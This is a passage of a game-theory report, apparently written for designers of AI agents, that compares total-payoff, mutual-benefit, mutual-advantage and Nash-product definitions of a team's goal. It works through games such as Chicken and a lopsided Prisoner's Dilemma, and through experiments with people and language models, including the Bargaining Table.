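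For this reason, Karpus and Radzvilas prefer to separate the question of which outcomes are most advantageous from that of how to coordinate on one. This separation makes sense for a theory, but an agent has to answer both questions before it can act. Radzvilas's game with three matches shows how the answers can conflict. The repair suggested above leaves two tied matches, which give the players 10 and 8 or 8 and 10. If the players choose between them at random, each expects only 4.5. The match that the repair discards would give them 8 and 9 (own arithmetic).

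Maximizing the total payoff has the same problem. In the expanded Hi-Lo game, Hi1 and Hi2 tie with a total of 20 each, and this criterion selects Lo only after the same adjustment for the chance of a mismatch.

### Gauthier's proposal and imagined bargains

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar rule as part of his theory of morality as an agreement between rational people. As Koons (1994) summarises it, Gauthier defined justice as a distribution of the net benefits of cooperation that maximises the minimum relative benefit to each participant. One can also put this in terms of concessions, as *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) explains. If a player obtains 0.9 of her possible gain, she has conceded 0.1 of it. In general,

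(bᵢ − uᵢ) / (bᵢ − rᵢ) = 1 − (uᵢ − rᵢ) / (bᵢ − rᵢ),

so making the smallest relative advantage as large as possible is the same as making the largest relative concession as small as possible (own derivation).

In his 2013 essay "Twenty-Five On", collected in *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier now argued that the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken and should be replaced by one based on Pareto efficiency and cooperation. According to Karpus and Radzvilas, he again wanted to maximise the smallest gain, measured from thresholds below which people would not cooperate, but he did not specify the thresholds and hinted that "social morality" might justify this kind of cooperation. Their own account relies instead on players trying to solve a game in a mutually advantageous way, and it proposes specific candidates for the reference point. Gauthier's 2013 version gives no answer in the High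 Maximin game until someone decides whether the first player's threshold is 0 or 9.

The theory of virtual bargaining, which Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater put forward in 2014, keeps the idea of an agreement but does without a team. Players who cannot communicate imagine the bargain they would have reached if they could. Each player treats the joint actions as possible agreements and discards any that someone could break to exploit the others. She works out which of the remaining agreements they would have settled on, and does her part if she has reason to believe the others are thinking the same way. In Hi-Lo, they would have agreed on (Hi, Hi).

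Karpus and Radzvilas's measure selects mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Virtual bargainers would not settle on that outcome, because they pursue their own interests throughout and each could exploit the other by defecting. Radzvilas sees stability as an advantage of the bargaining approach, since individual reasoners can exploit people who reason as a team. If the game recurs in a population, the individual reasoners may eventually displace the team reasoners.

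Misyak and Chater judge an agreement by its Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. In *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas (2016) objects that this requires a unique non-agreement point, which games with several equilibria lack. In his thesis, he adds that the product ignores relevant information about other ways the players could have divided the gains.

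He instead proposes a "benefit-equilibrating" solution, which compares how much of their largest possible advantage the players give up. If the aim is to make these losses as equal as possible, the best match in his three-option game is the one with payoffs of 8 and 9. The players lose 0.2 and 0.1 there, while in each of the other matches one player loses 0.2 and the other loses nothing (own arithmetic). This gives the players a single match to aim for, but it rejects another that is better for the second player and no worse for the first.

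The missing non-agreement point causes the same problem in the High Maximin game as the choice of reference point did. Both (U, L) and (D, R) are agreements that neither player could gain by breaking. If failing to agree would leave both players with 0, the Nash products are 10 × 1 = 10 for (U, L) and 9 × 10 = 90 for (D, R), so the players would settle on (D, R). If failing to agree would leave them with their maximin levels, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for (U, L) and 0 × 10 = 0 for (D, R), so they would settle on (U, L) (own arithmetic).

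## Finding the games in which the definitions disagree

In Hi-Lo, a designer's agent will choose Hi under any of the definitions, provided the designer adds some ranking to the mutual-benefit test. In the High Maximin game, the agent's choice depends on both the definition and the baseline from which the designer measures gains. For any other small game, she can check by hand whether these choices affect what the agent does.

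1. List every joint action with each player's payoff. Two players with two actions each have four joint actions, and three such players have eight.
2. Add the payoffs in each joint action and mark the largest total, including any ties.
3. For each of a player's actions, find the least it can pay her. The highest of these figures is her maximin level. Mark every joint action that passes Sugden's mutual-benefit test, including its condition on subgroups if there are three or more players.
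4. Choose a reference point for each player and score every joint action with the mutual-advantage measure. Mark the highest score, ignoring any joint action that puts somebody below her maximin level.
5. Repeat step 4 with another reference point.
6. See whether the same joint action comes out of every step.

Suppose two players must choose the same one of two options. X gives the first player 10 and the second 3, Y gives each of them 6, and a mismatch gives them nothing. The totals are 13 for X and 12 for Y, so the total-payoff definition selects X. Both players' maximin levels are 0, so X and Y both pass the mutual-benefit test. Counting from 0, X gives the second player only half of his possible gain, while Y gives the first player 0.6 of hers and the second all of his, so the mutual-advantage measure selects Y (own arithmetic). The disagreement is mild, because neither option leaves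 either player worse off than they could have been alone, and switching from X to Y lowers the total by one unit.

### When the definitions have to agree

If all members of a team receive identical payoffs in every cell, the sum and the mutual-advantage measure cannot disagree. When each of n players gets u, the total is n × u, which rises with u. Each player's share of her possible gain, (u − r) / (b − r), also rises with u. The shares may differ, because the players control different actions and so can have different maximin levels, but the smallest share still rises with u. Both definitions therefore select the joint actions with the highest u (own derivation). The mutual-benefit test may also admit others, as it admits (Lo, Lo). The exception is again a game in which one player can guarantee the highest payoff by herself, since nothing then passes the test and a measure that counts from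 her maximin level gives no result.

The two definitions can agree even when the players' payoffs differ. If a joint action gives every player the best payoff she can get in the game, it has the largest total and a score of 1. Suppose two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, a stag is worth 4 to each if they hunt it together, and anyone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together gives both hunters their best payoff, so both definitions select it. It is also the only joint action that passes the mutual-benefit test, since either hunter can secure 3 with a hare (own arithmetic). Multiplying one hunter's payoffs by 100 wouldn't change these results, so the designer doesn't have to compare the hunters' payoffs.

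The two definitions can also agree in games with some conflict of interest. A two-player game is symmetric if the players could swap positions without changing what either position offers. Both players then have the same best payoff and the same reference point, so the measure ranks outcomes by the smaller of the two payoffs. If the players share the largest total equally, no other joint action can give both of them more than half of that total, because its own total would then be larger. The measure therefore selects the same outcome as the sum (own derivation). In a symmetric game, the two can disagree only if some joint action with the largest total divides it unequally.

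This explains why the definitions agree in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Karpus and Gold point out that maximising the average selects mutual cooperation in any version where that outcome has the highest average, as it does with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a lone defector received 5 instead of 3, the two outcomes with a lone defector would tie for the largest total, at 5, but the measure of mutual advantage would still select mutual cooperation from the definite choices (own arithmetic).

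### A lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma

Karpus and Radzvilas raise that payoff for the first player only:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player can still guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, and 1 is also the worst payoff either can get from rationalizable play. The next table shows gains relative to 1 and uses 1 as each player's fallback payoff in the Nash product (own arithmetic).

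| Joint action | Total | First player's share | Second player's share | Score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (C, D) | 3 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | Excluded |
| (D, C) | 5 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | Excluded |
| (D, D) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that wants the largest total will have the first player defect while the second cooperates, because this raises the total from 4 to 5. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that passes the mutual-benefit test, and it has the highest mutual advantage and Nash product.

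Karpus and Radzvilas object that the total-payoff plan demands "a complete sacrifice" of the second player's interests for the benefit of the first player alone. The second player gets his worst payoff in the game and would have done better to ignore the team and defect. A supporter of maximizing total payoff can reply that, compared with mutual cooperation, the first player gains 3 and the second loses only 2. That is true if their units are comparable, but the second player still has no reason of his own to take part.

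The objection depends on Karpus and Radzvilas's explicit assumption that team members do not share out their payoffs afterwards. If they could, the table would have to include sharing among the actions. Suppose the first player can also defect and hand over 2.5 if her partner has cooperated. Each player then gets 2.5 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. The plan in which she uses this option and he cooperates passes the mutual-benefit test. It scores 3/8 counting from the maximin levels, against 1/4 for mutual cooperation, and matches the largest total of 5 (own arithmetic). The total-payoff definition would allow the transfer but not require it.

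Whether the definitions disagree also depends on the units of payoff. If one unit of the first player's payoff is worth k units of the second's, the totals are 2k + 2 for mutual cooperation, 5k when only the first player defects and 3 when only the second does. Mutual cooperation therefore has the largest total, and the definitions agree, only when k is between 1/2 and 2/3. The zero-one rule sets k at 3/5, because the first player's payoffs span 5 units and the second's span 3. Under that rule the total is 16/15 for mutual cooperation and 1 for either kind of lone defection (own arithmetic), so a designer who adds zero-one scores will agree with the mutual-advantage accounts here.

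### Losses that even out

A player's sacrifice is easier to accept if she expects to play many such games. Suppose chance decides who takes the first position in each game. Under the total-payoff plan, a player gets 5 in that position and 0 in the other, for an average of 2.5, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. The probability that she has earned less than she would have from steady cooperation is about 17 per cent after ten games and about 2 per cent after a hundred (own arithmetic). Her partner can change from game to game, as long as most of the people she meets follow the same plan.

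This is a good reason to follow the plan, but not a reason to prefer total payoff to mutual advantage. If losses even out, the players can treat the whole series as one game. In the shortest such series, they play twice and swap positions, so each player can secure 2 and can get at most 8. The total-payoff plan gives each of them 5 and scores (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 1/2. Cooperating throughout gives each of them 4 and scores 1/3 (own arithmetic). The plan also passes the mutual-benefit test, so it now satisfies every definition. The definitions still disagree when losses do not even out, for instance when the same player is always in the second position. After a hundred games he has nothing, although he could have secured 100 by defecting every time.

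A designer therefore has to decide how much play the table should cover before she compares the definitions. If her agent will meet a stranger only once, and neither can rely on a wider practice, she should analyse the single game.

### Allowing the players to randomise

In the preprint of their paper, Karpus and Radzvilas report that their measure selects mutual cooperation in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they discuss, with or without randomised choices. Karpus and Gold make a similar claim for an earlier form of the measure, which scaled each player's payoffs from 0 at worst to 100 at best. The claim is correct for definite choices, but it appears to be wrong for the lopsided version if the players can randomise.

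Suppose the second player cooperates for certain and the first cooperates with probability p. She expects 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p and he expects 2p. Counting from 1, their shares are

(4 − 3p) / 4 and (2p − 1) / 2.

At p = 1 her share is 1/4 and his is 1/2, and she can raise hers by defecting some of the time. The two shares are equal at p = 6/7, where both are 5/14, or about 0.36, which is higher than the score of 1/4 for certain cooperation. She then expects about 2.43 and he expects about 1.71, so both remain above their maximin levels. Having the second player randomise as well does not improve the score. If shares are measured from the players' worst payoffs instead of their maximin levels, the best probability is 15/19, which gives a score of 10/19, compared with 2/5 for certain cooperation (own arithmetic).

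The rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma is unaffected, because changing the scale cannot alter anyone's share. The lopsided game is different because the first player's preference for defecting alone has actually become stronger relative to her other outcomes.

This error about one example does not affect the definition. Karpus and Radzvilas also note that theorists disagree about whether randomising makes sense in a one-off game. But the corrected result weakens their objection to the sum, because a second player who follows their measure must accept a one-in-seven chance of (5, 0), the outcome they call a complete sacrifice. If the first player got more than 5 by defecting while the second cooperated, she would defect more often, though never more than a quarter of the time. The Nash product has the same tendency in a weaker form. With fallback payoffs of 1, it is highest when she cooperates with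 probability 11/12 (own arithmetic). A designer who finds this unacceptable can prevent the agent from randomising.

### Chicken

The lopsided game gives the first player a larger prize than the second. In Chicken the players' positions are identical, so the quarrel over the total cannot come from a difference in what they stand to win. Each player can hold firm or yield. Karpus and Radzvilas use these payoffs:

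| | Second player yields | Second player holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds firm | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player yields | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |

Best-response reasoning gives three equilibria. In two, one player yields and the other holds firm. In the third, each player holds firm with probability 6/7 and has an expected payoff of 10/7.

The total payoff is 11 if exactly one player yields, 8 if both do and 0 if neither does, so the two lopsided outcomes, in which only one player yields, tie for the highest total. Mutual advantage is highest when both yield. Measured from 0, the worst payoff in the game, it is 0.4 for mutual yielding and 0.1 for a lopsided outcome. Measured from the maximin level, which is 1 for both players, it is 1/3 for mutual yielding and 0 for a lopsided outcome. The Nash product is also higher for mutual yielding, at 16 against 10 with fallbacks of 0 and 9 against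 0 with fallbacks of 1 (own arithmetic).

Mutual yielding is also the only outcome that passes the mutual-benefit test. A player who yields alone gets 1, which is exactly what yielding guarantees her. Changing that number would not make this outcome pass, because in any game with this structure the worst result of yielding is that the other player holds firm, so her maximin level would change with her payoff.

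Changing the units cannot settle this disagreement, as it could in the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. If the first player's unit is worth k of the second's, mutual yielding has a total of 4k + 4, and the two lopsided outcomes have totals of 10k + 1 and k + 10. For mutual yielding to match or beat both, k would have to be at most 1/2 and also at least 2 (own arithmetic), so no exchange rate gives it the highest total.

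The lopsided outcomes, which the total-payoff definition selects, have the advantage of being equilibria, so a player who knows that her partner will follow the plan cannot gain by abandoning it. Karpus and Radzvilas's measure selects mutual yielding, where each player is strongly tempted to hold firm because doing so would raise her payoff from 4 to 10.

But the players have to know which lopsided outcome to aim for, and they can't choose by total because the two are tied. If each player picks one of the two tied plans at random, all four joint actions are equally likely, and the expected total is (11 + 0 + 8 + 11) / 4 = 7.5. Mutual yielding gives 8 for certain (own arithmetic), so two people who care only about the total would do better if both yielded than if both guessed.

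They can do better still if they randomise with the right odds. Since nothing distinguishes their positions, suppose both must yield with the same probability y. The expected total is

2y(1 − y) × 11 + y² × 8 = 22y − 14y²,

which is highest at y = 11/14, where it is about 8.64. Each player then expects about 4.32 (own arithmetic). This is the very mixture that Karpus and Radzvilas obtain from their measure when they allow randomised choices. The match is no accident. Players who use the same mixture in a symmetric game have the same expected payoff, so raising the total and raising the smaller payoff amount to the same thing.

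In Chicken between strangers, the two definitions disagree in principle but recommend the same behaviour once the total-payoff reasoner allows for the risk of a collision. The disagreement returns if the players can tell themselves apart. A rule that the car on the main road goes first would let two total-payoff reasoners reach a total of 11. In a single meeting, however, the driver on the side road gains nothing from that rule, so it fails the mutual-benefit test. Yet Sugden's favourite examples of mutually beneficial practices are conventions about who gives way on the road. These examples are consistent with the test if each driver is on the main road about half the time. She then averages 5.5 per meeting, compared with the 1 she could secure (own arithmetic), so the practice as a whole passes.

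The definitions agree in some games of this kind. The hawk-dove game has the same structure as Chicken, but two doves get 4 in total, while a hawk and a dove get 3. The two doves share the largest total equally, so peace is the best outcome under both definitions.

### How the games compare

In the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the test, the measure and the Nash product agree with each other and disagree with total payoff, at least for definite choices. This weakens the description of the debate as a contest between a single team utility function and mutual advantage. Bacharach allowed a team to use Nash's principles of fairness, and a follower who did so would agree with Karpus and Radzvilas in both games. The accounts disagree there about whether a large gain to one member can make up for leaving another with no more than she could have secured alone, or even less.

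The table below applies every definition to the main games discussed so far. The selections are my own calculations, except those taken from the games' sources. The table considers only definite choices and uses the payoffs as given, including those in money. The last two columns count gains from the maximin levels, with the alternative in brackets where counting from the worst payoffs would change the selection. The measure and the Nash product make the same selection in 16 of the 19 games, all except the Confidence Game, the car in the ditch and the three matches. The reference point changes a selection in only three games, but in two of them, High Maximin and the choice between the gate and the joint task, it determines whether the measure agrees with the total or with the mutual-benefit test.

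| Game | Largest total | Passes the mutual-benefit test | Highest mutual advantage | Highest Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | (Hi, Hi) | (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) | (Hi, Hi) | (Hi, Hi) |
| Expanded Hi-Lo, ignoring the risk of a mismatch | Hi1 and Hi2 matches tie | All three matches | Hi1 and Hi2 matches tie | Hi1 and Hi2 matches tie |
| X or Y | X | X and Y | Y | Y |
| Meeting north or south, in pounds | South | North and south | North | North |
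| Three matches: (10, 8), (8, 10), (8, 9) | First two tie | All three | All three tie | First two tie |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, rescaled | (D, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, lopsided | (D, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| Dilemma Game | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Hawks and doves | Two doves | Two doves | Two doves | Two doves |
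| Chicken | One yields (two-way tie) | Both yield | Both yield | Both yield |
| Game with payoffs of 200 and 100 for differing choices | Differing choices (two-way tie) | Differing choices | Differing choices (two-way tie) | Differing choices (two-way tie) |
| Trust Game | A sends; keeping and returning tie | A sends, B returns | A sends, B returns | A sends, B returns |
| Market Game | A sends, B returns | A sends, B returns | A sends, B returns | A sends, B returns |
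| Confidence Game | Holding ties with sending and returning | None | None (A holds) | A holds |
| Snowdrift Game | Anyone digs (seven-way tie) | All dig | All dig | All dig |
| Car in the ditch | Two push (three-way tie) | None | Two or three push (four-way tie) | Two push (three-way tie) |
| Open gate or joint task | Open gate | Joint task | Joint task (open gate) | Joint task (open gate) |
| High Maximin | (D, R) | (U, L) | (U, L) ((D, R)) | (U, L) ((D, R)) |

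## Judging which definition a partner is likely to use

A designer who knows where the definitions conflict still has to predict which one her agent's partner will follow. Most experiments on team reasoning offer little evidence about this, because they used games in which the definitions don't conflict.

Karpus and Gold explain that an experiment on team reasoning tests several hypotheses at once: that people sometimes reason as a team, that this particular game leads them to do so, and that the experimenter has correctly identified the team's goal. It also depends on the amounts of money in the table matching what the players care about. If the prediction fails, any of these could be wrong. Experimenters therefore tend to choose games in which hardly anyone would dispute the team's goal. This gives a cleaner test of whether people reason as a team, but a successful prediction then does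 not show which definition of the goal is right. More data of the same kind would not help, because both definitions fit it equally well.

### What a game needs to separate the definitions

A game that shows which definition a player uses should make the two definitions recommend different actions to that player, and self-interest should not already recommend one of them. The lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma only partly meets these conditions. The second player should cooperate under both definitions, so his cooperation doesn't show which one he uses. The first player should defect to maximise the total and cooperate for mutual advantage, but a selfish player would also defect, so only her cooperation is informative. It counts against the total-payoff definition, although she may just dislike taking everything (own analysis).

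The choice between X and Y is a better test of which definition a partner uses. X pays the first player 10 and the second 3, Y pays each of them 6, and a mismatch pays nothing, so a player who maximises the total would choose X and one who seeks mutual advantage would choose Y. The main rival explanation is level-k theory, in which people reason individually and only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level below. At level 1, the first player chooses X because she might get 10, and the second chooses Y because he might get 6. At level 2, each expects the other to do this, so the first player chooses Y and the second chooses X.

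From level 1 upwards, then, players in one role always choose X and players in the other always choose Y, while level-0 players choose each half the time. If both roles contain the same mix of levels, the percentages of first and second players who choose X must add up to 100. People who want the largest total choose X in either role, which raises the sum, while people who want mutual advantage choose Y in either role, which lowers it. If 60 per cent of first players and 70 per cent of second players chose X, those who want the largest total would outnumber those who want mutual advantage by 30 percentage points (own derivation). Someone who reasons individually but dislikes inequality might also choose Y in both roles, so the test shows what people aim for, which is what the designer needs to know, but not whether they reason as a team.

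### Experiments in which the definitions agree

Bardsley and colleagues (2010) ran coordination experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which later gave language models some of the same tasks, reports around 50 participants in the original experiments. In one game, two players had to match on one of four options. Matching on any of the first three paid each player 10, and matching on the fourth paid 9, so team reasoners should choose the 9, just as they should choose Lo in the expanded Hi-Lo game. A level-1 player, who expects their partner to choose at random, should never choose the 9, because its expected payoff is 2.25 and that of each 10 is 2.5.

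Large majorities chose the team's option in Amsterdam but not in Nottingham. Karpus and Gold read the Nottingham results as closer to individual reasoning. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) say that people there chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. The other tasks in the session may explain the difference, since in Amsterdam they involved picking the odd one out, which could have drawn attention to the 9. Both players receive the same payoff from every match, so the experiment favours neither definition of the team's goal.

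*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) seems to come closer, because one of its experiments offered equality and the largest total as separate options. The 81 participants, mostly undergraduates, each read four short stories and chose one of five ways to assign money to themselves and a partner. In a story about raising money for charity, the options included £3 for each, £5 for oneself and £6 for the partner, and £6 for oneself and £4 for the partner. Each player received what she assigned to herself plus what her partner assigned to her. The table gives the percentages who chose three of the options.

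| Story | Most equal | Largest total | Most for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money for charity | 5 | 59 | 35 |
| Campaigning against a crop trial | 11 | 49 | 36 |
| Prize draw | 16 | 23 | 54 |
| Online poker | 6 | 22 | 59 |

The first two rows don't show that players put the total ahead of equality, because two players who choose the same option always receive the same amount. In the charity story, each gets £11 if both choose the largest total and £6 if both choose the equal assignment, so a player who wants both to gain as much as possible makes the same choice as one who wants the largest total (own arithmetic).

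The participants' expectations are more informative. Across the charity and campaign stories, people chose the largest total 88 times, and in 20 of those cases they expected their partner to choose something else (my calculation from the percentages). A person who wants the largest total would still choose it then, whereas Sugden's schema requires assurance that the partner will do the same. Those 20 choices are some evidence for the total-payoff definition, though plain generosity would produce them too. In the other 68 cases, people expected their partner to make the same choice, which fits the schema, but they may just have assumed that others think as they do.

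The share of people who chose the team's option also varied with the story, from about half when the money was for a cause to less than a quarter in the gambling story. The amounts differed between stories too, so the setting may not explain the whole change.

In their second experiment, the same people played five abstract games with three options each. Between 53 and 57 per cent chose the team's option in four of the games, and 86 per cent did in the other. Karpus and Gold note that every account of the team's goal predicts the same outcome in these games. They also report Sugden's suggestion that a population of 50 per cent team reasoners, 40 per cent level-1 players and 10 per cent random choosers would produce these results. The team's option is the single best response to a random partner only in the game with 86 per cent, so level-1 players would have chosen it there too (own arithmetic).

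### Choosing between an equal match and a larger total

Faillo and colleagues used coordination games that come closer to separating the definitions. Each player chose one of three slices of a pie, and both won something only if they chose the same slice. Two of the slices were interchangeable because they paid the same amounts, or the same amounts with the players swapped. The third was the odd slice. The researchers assumed that the team's value rises with each player's payoff, treats the players alike and does not favour inequality. If so, a team that allows for the risk of a mismatch should always choose the odd slice.

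Karpus and Gold give results for eleven such games from a 2013 version of the study. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations. They count gains from 0 and leave out the risk of a mismatch.

| Interchangeable slices | Odd slice | Chose odd slice | Largest total | Highest mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10), (10, 9) | (9, 9) | 74% | Pair | All tie |
| (9, 10), (10, 9) | (11, 11) | 99% | Odd | Odd |
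| (9, 10), (10, 9) | (9, 8) | 4% | Pair | Pair |
| (9, 10), (10, 9) | (11, 10) | 80% | Odd | Odd |
| (10, 10) twice | (9, 9) | 18% | Pair | Pair |
| (10, 10) twice | (11, 11) | 96% | Odd | Odd |
| (10, 10) twice | (9, 8) | 18% | Pair | Pair |
| (10, 10) twice | (11, 10) | 52% | Odd | Odd |
| (9, 12), (12, 9) | (10, 11) | 73% | All tie | Odd |
| (10, 10) twice | (11, 9) | 30% | All tie | Pair |
| (9, 11), (11, 9) | (10, 10) | 86% | All tie | Odd |

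Two of these games offer an odd slice worth 9 to each player. 74 per cent chose it when the other slices paid 9 to one player and 10 to the other, but only 18 per cent did when the others paid 10 to each. Someone who wants the largest total and allows for the risk of a mismatch should choose the odd slice in both games, because it gives a total of 18 for certain, while guessing between the others gives an expected total of 9.5 or 10. Someone who wants the largest total but ignores that risk should not choose the odd slice in either game.

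Karpus and Gold show that the mutual-advantage measure can explain both results. With payoffs of 9 and 10, the player who does worse already gets 9, so all three slices score 0.9 and the players can use the odd one to coordinate. With payoffs of 10 each, both players would get less from the odd slice, so the measure rules it out.

In three other games, every slice had the same total. In the two games where the odd slice was more equal than the others, 73 and 86 per cent of people chose it, compared with 30 per cent in the third, where it was less equal. People who cared only about the total would have had the same reason to choose it in all three games.

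Suppose players first find the best slices under one definition and then choose the odd slice if it is among them. Under this rule, the mutual advantage measure correctly predicts, in all eleven games, whether a majority will choose the odd slice. The Nash product does so in ten games and total payoff in nine (own arithmetic).

This is the best evidence here that people aim at mutual advantage, but it is not strong. Only two games separate the measure from the total, and the comparison was made after the results were known. Choosing the slice whose smaller payoff is highest, in plain money, also succeeds in all eleven games, so the results don't support the measure's way of scaling gains in particular. Level-k theory can account for the game with the (11, 9) slice, because a level-1 first player would choose that slice and a level-1 second player would choose one of the others. Faillo and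 colleagues conclude instead from their experiments that more equal payoffs make people more likely to reason collectively in the first place. The games also can't show how much total payoff people would give up for equality, since a more equal slice never lowered the total by more than 1 (own arithmetic).

Karpus and Gold mention another candidate, a three-option game from a 2014 experiment by Colman, Pulford and Lawrence. One outcome pays the players 2 and 5, which is the largest total, and another pays them 3 each, which Karpus and Gold say mutual advantage would favour. This holds if the smaller gains are compared in units of payoff. But the measure scales each player's gain by the most that player could gain, and the first player can get at most 3 while the second can get 5. Counting from 0, the unequal outcome scores 2/3 and the equal one only 0.6. Counting from the maximin levels,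 which are 1 for both players, the two outcomes tie (own arithmetic). The game can therefore distinguish maximising the total from preferring equal payoffs, but not from maximising mutual advantage as the measure defines it. The results would not have settled the matter in any case, because players spread their choices over most of the options.

A conflict of interest can also prevent coordination when neither definition favors one option over the other. Faillo and colleagues describe experiments by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich in which one of two options had a label that stood out. Players coordinated well when their payoffs were the same, but did no better than chance when they preferred different options even slightly. A later experiment with a different presentation found better coordination between players with conflicting preferences, but the conflict still reduced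 it.

### What people do before and after agreeing to trade

Isoni and colleagues tested mutual benefit in a setting closer to ordinary life. They had 204 people at the University of East Anglia trade in anonymous groups of four for 60 rounds. In each round, an owner had something worth nothing to her and between £9.50 and £13.50 to a buyer. The price was between £3 and £11, and delivery cost the owner between £0.50 and £4.50. Each player knew the price and her own side of the bargain, and chose whether to enter. If both entered, either both had to complete the trade, or one had to send first and the other could then send in return or keep everything. Players knew before entering whether they would have this chance to cheat.

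The good was always worth at least £5 more to the buyer than it cost to deliver. Two people who wanted the largest total would therefore agree to every trade, including those that left one of them with a loss. If each player entered whenever completing the trade would bring her a profit, they would trade in 76 per cent of rounds (own arithmetic). Players actually began a trade in 31.5 per cent of rounds in a market where the rules forced completion 70 per cent of the time, and in 19.8 per cent where the rules forced it 30 per cent of the time. The risk of being cheated would also keep selfish people out, so these low rates do not establish that players wanted mutual benefit. But they are hard to reconcile with many people being willing to accept a loss to raise the total.

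Once trades had begun, both players sent in 70.2 per cent of cases in the more reliable market and 42.7 per cent in the other, including trades in which neither player could cheat. Isoni and colleagues also report that players who had to send had a partner who sent too in 80.8 per cent of cases in the more reliable market and 49.8 per cent in the other. If the second pair of percentages counts trades with no chance to cheat once for each player, about a third of those who could have cheated sent instead, in both markets (own arithmetic).

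The researchers find strong evidence that people look after themselves when deciding whether to enter, but that some give up a gain afterwards to do what the other person expects, as their Principle of Mutual Benefit predicts. The principle also predicts that people will be more honest in a market where honesty is more common, but the researchers find no evidence of that in the experiment.

The results favour mutual benefit over the largest total, with some reservations. Isoni and colleagues recognise that entering a trade is like making a promise, and people may keep promises without thinking about anybody's benefit. Participants would also have met each of the other three members of their group about 20 times on average (own arithmetic). Although they could not identify one another, they had some reason to keep the group honest, which a stranger in a single game would not have.

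### When people know that their partner is a machine

The people in all these experiments believed they were playing with other people. *Algorithm exploitation*, published in 2021 by Karpus and other colleagues, reported nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agent to be as cooperative as a person, but were less willing to return its cooperation and more willing to exploit it. A 2025 follow-up found this difference among people in the United States but not in Japan.

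Both definitions count the machine's payoff, but a person may think that a machine has no interests, or that its payoff belongs to a company. She could then want the largest total, or want everyone to gain, and still see no reason to leave anything for the machine. If only her own payoff counts, she should defect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma under either definition (own analysis). Exploiting a machine is therefore poor evidence of the goal she would pursue with a partner whose interests she recognised. It is better evidence that designers cannot assume people will treat a machine as a member of the team.

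### Language models and the Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people in several games that require coordination without communication. In the tasks from Amsterdam and Nottingham, players had to choose the same word or phrase from a list. Both got the same payoff from any match, so these tasks could not reveal a team's goal, but they showed that models and people can disagree about which option stands out. When asked to match on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate.

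The researchers measured such differences by multiplying the number of options by the chance that two randomly selected players made the same choice. Guessing would score about 1. People who were trying to coordinate scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Mixing their choices with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lowered these scores by 0.54 and 0.87. The researchers had told the model that its partner was another language model, which may explain some of the drop. When they told it to think like someone from the same city as its partner, the scores dropped by 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

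The Bargaining Table adds a conflict of interest. Two players occupy squares on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several disks, each with a value. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to herself or to the other. If they agree about a disk, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of the disk's value.

In one of the boards, the disks are worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2. Giving each disk to the nearest player splits the value 6–6. Every division that both players agree on totals 12, even one that gives everything to one player, so the total-payoff definition ranks them equally. They all pass the mutual-benefit test too, because even a player who gets nothing does better than the loss of 2.4 that a partner could cause by disputing every disk. Only the mutual-advantage measure ranks an even division higher. Measured from −2.4, the 6–6 split scores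 0.58 and the 12–0 split scores 0.17 (own arithmetic).

The human data come from 93 university students in an earlier study by Dor Mizrahi, Inon Zuckerman and Ilan Laufer. Aharon and colleagues matched the students' recorded choices with those of language models and simple rules. They call the sum of the two payoffs "social welfare". The table gives the total payoffs over all the boards.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Sum |
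|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Language model | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Student | Language model | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Nearest-player rule | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disk | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The students and the model both did better when paired with each other than students did when paired with other students. Aharon and colleagues conclude that the model behaves much like a cooperative player. But a high sum here shows only that the players disputed fewer disks. When both players claim everything, each loses 20.8, so the disks are worth 104 in total. Combined with the sums, this implies that two students disputed about 36 per cent of the value, and a student and a model about 30 per cent (own arithmetic).

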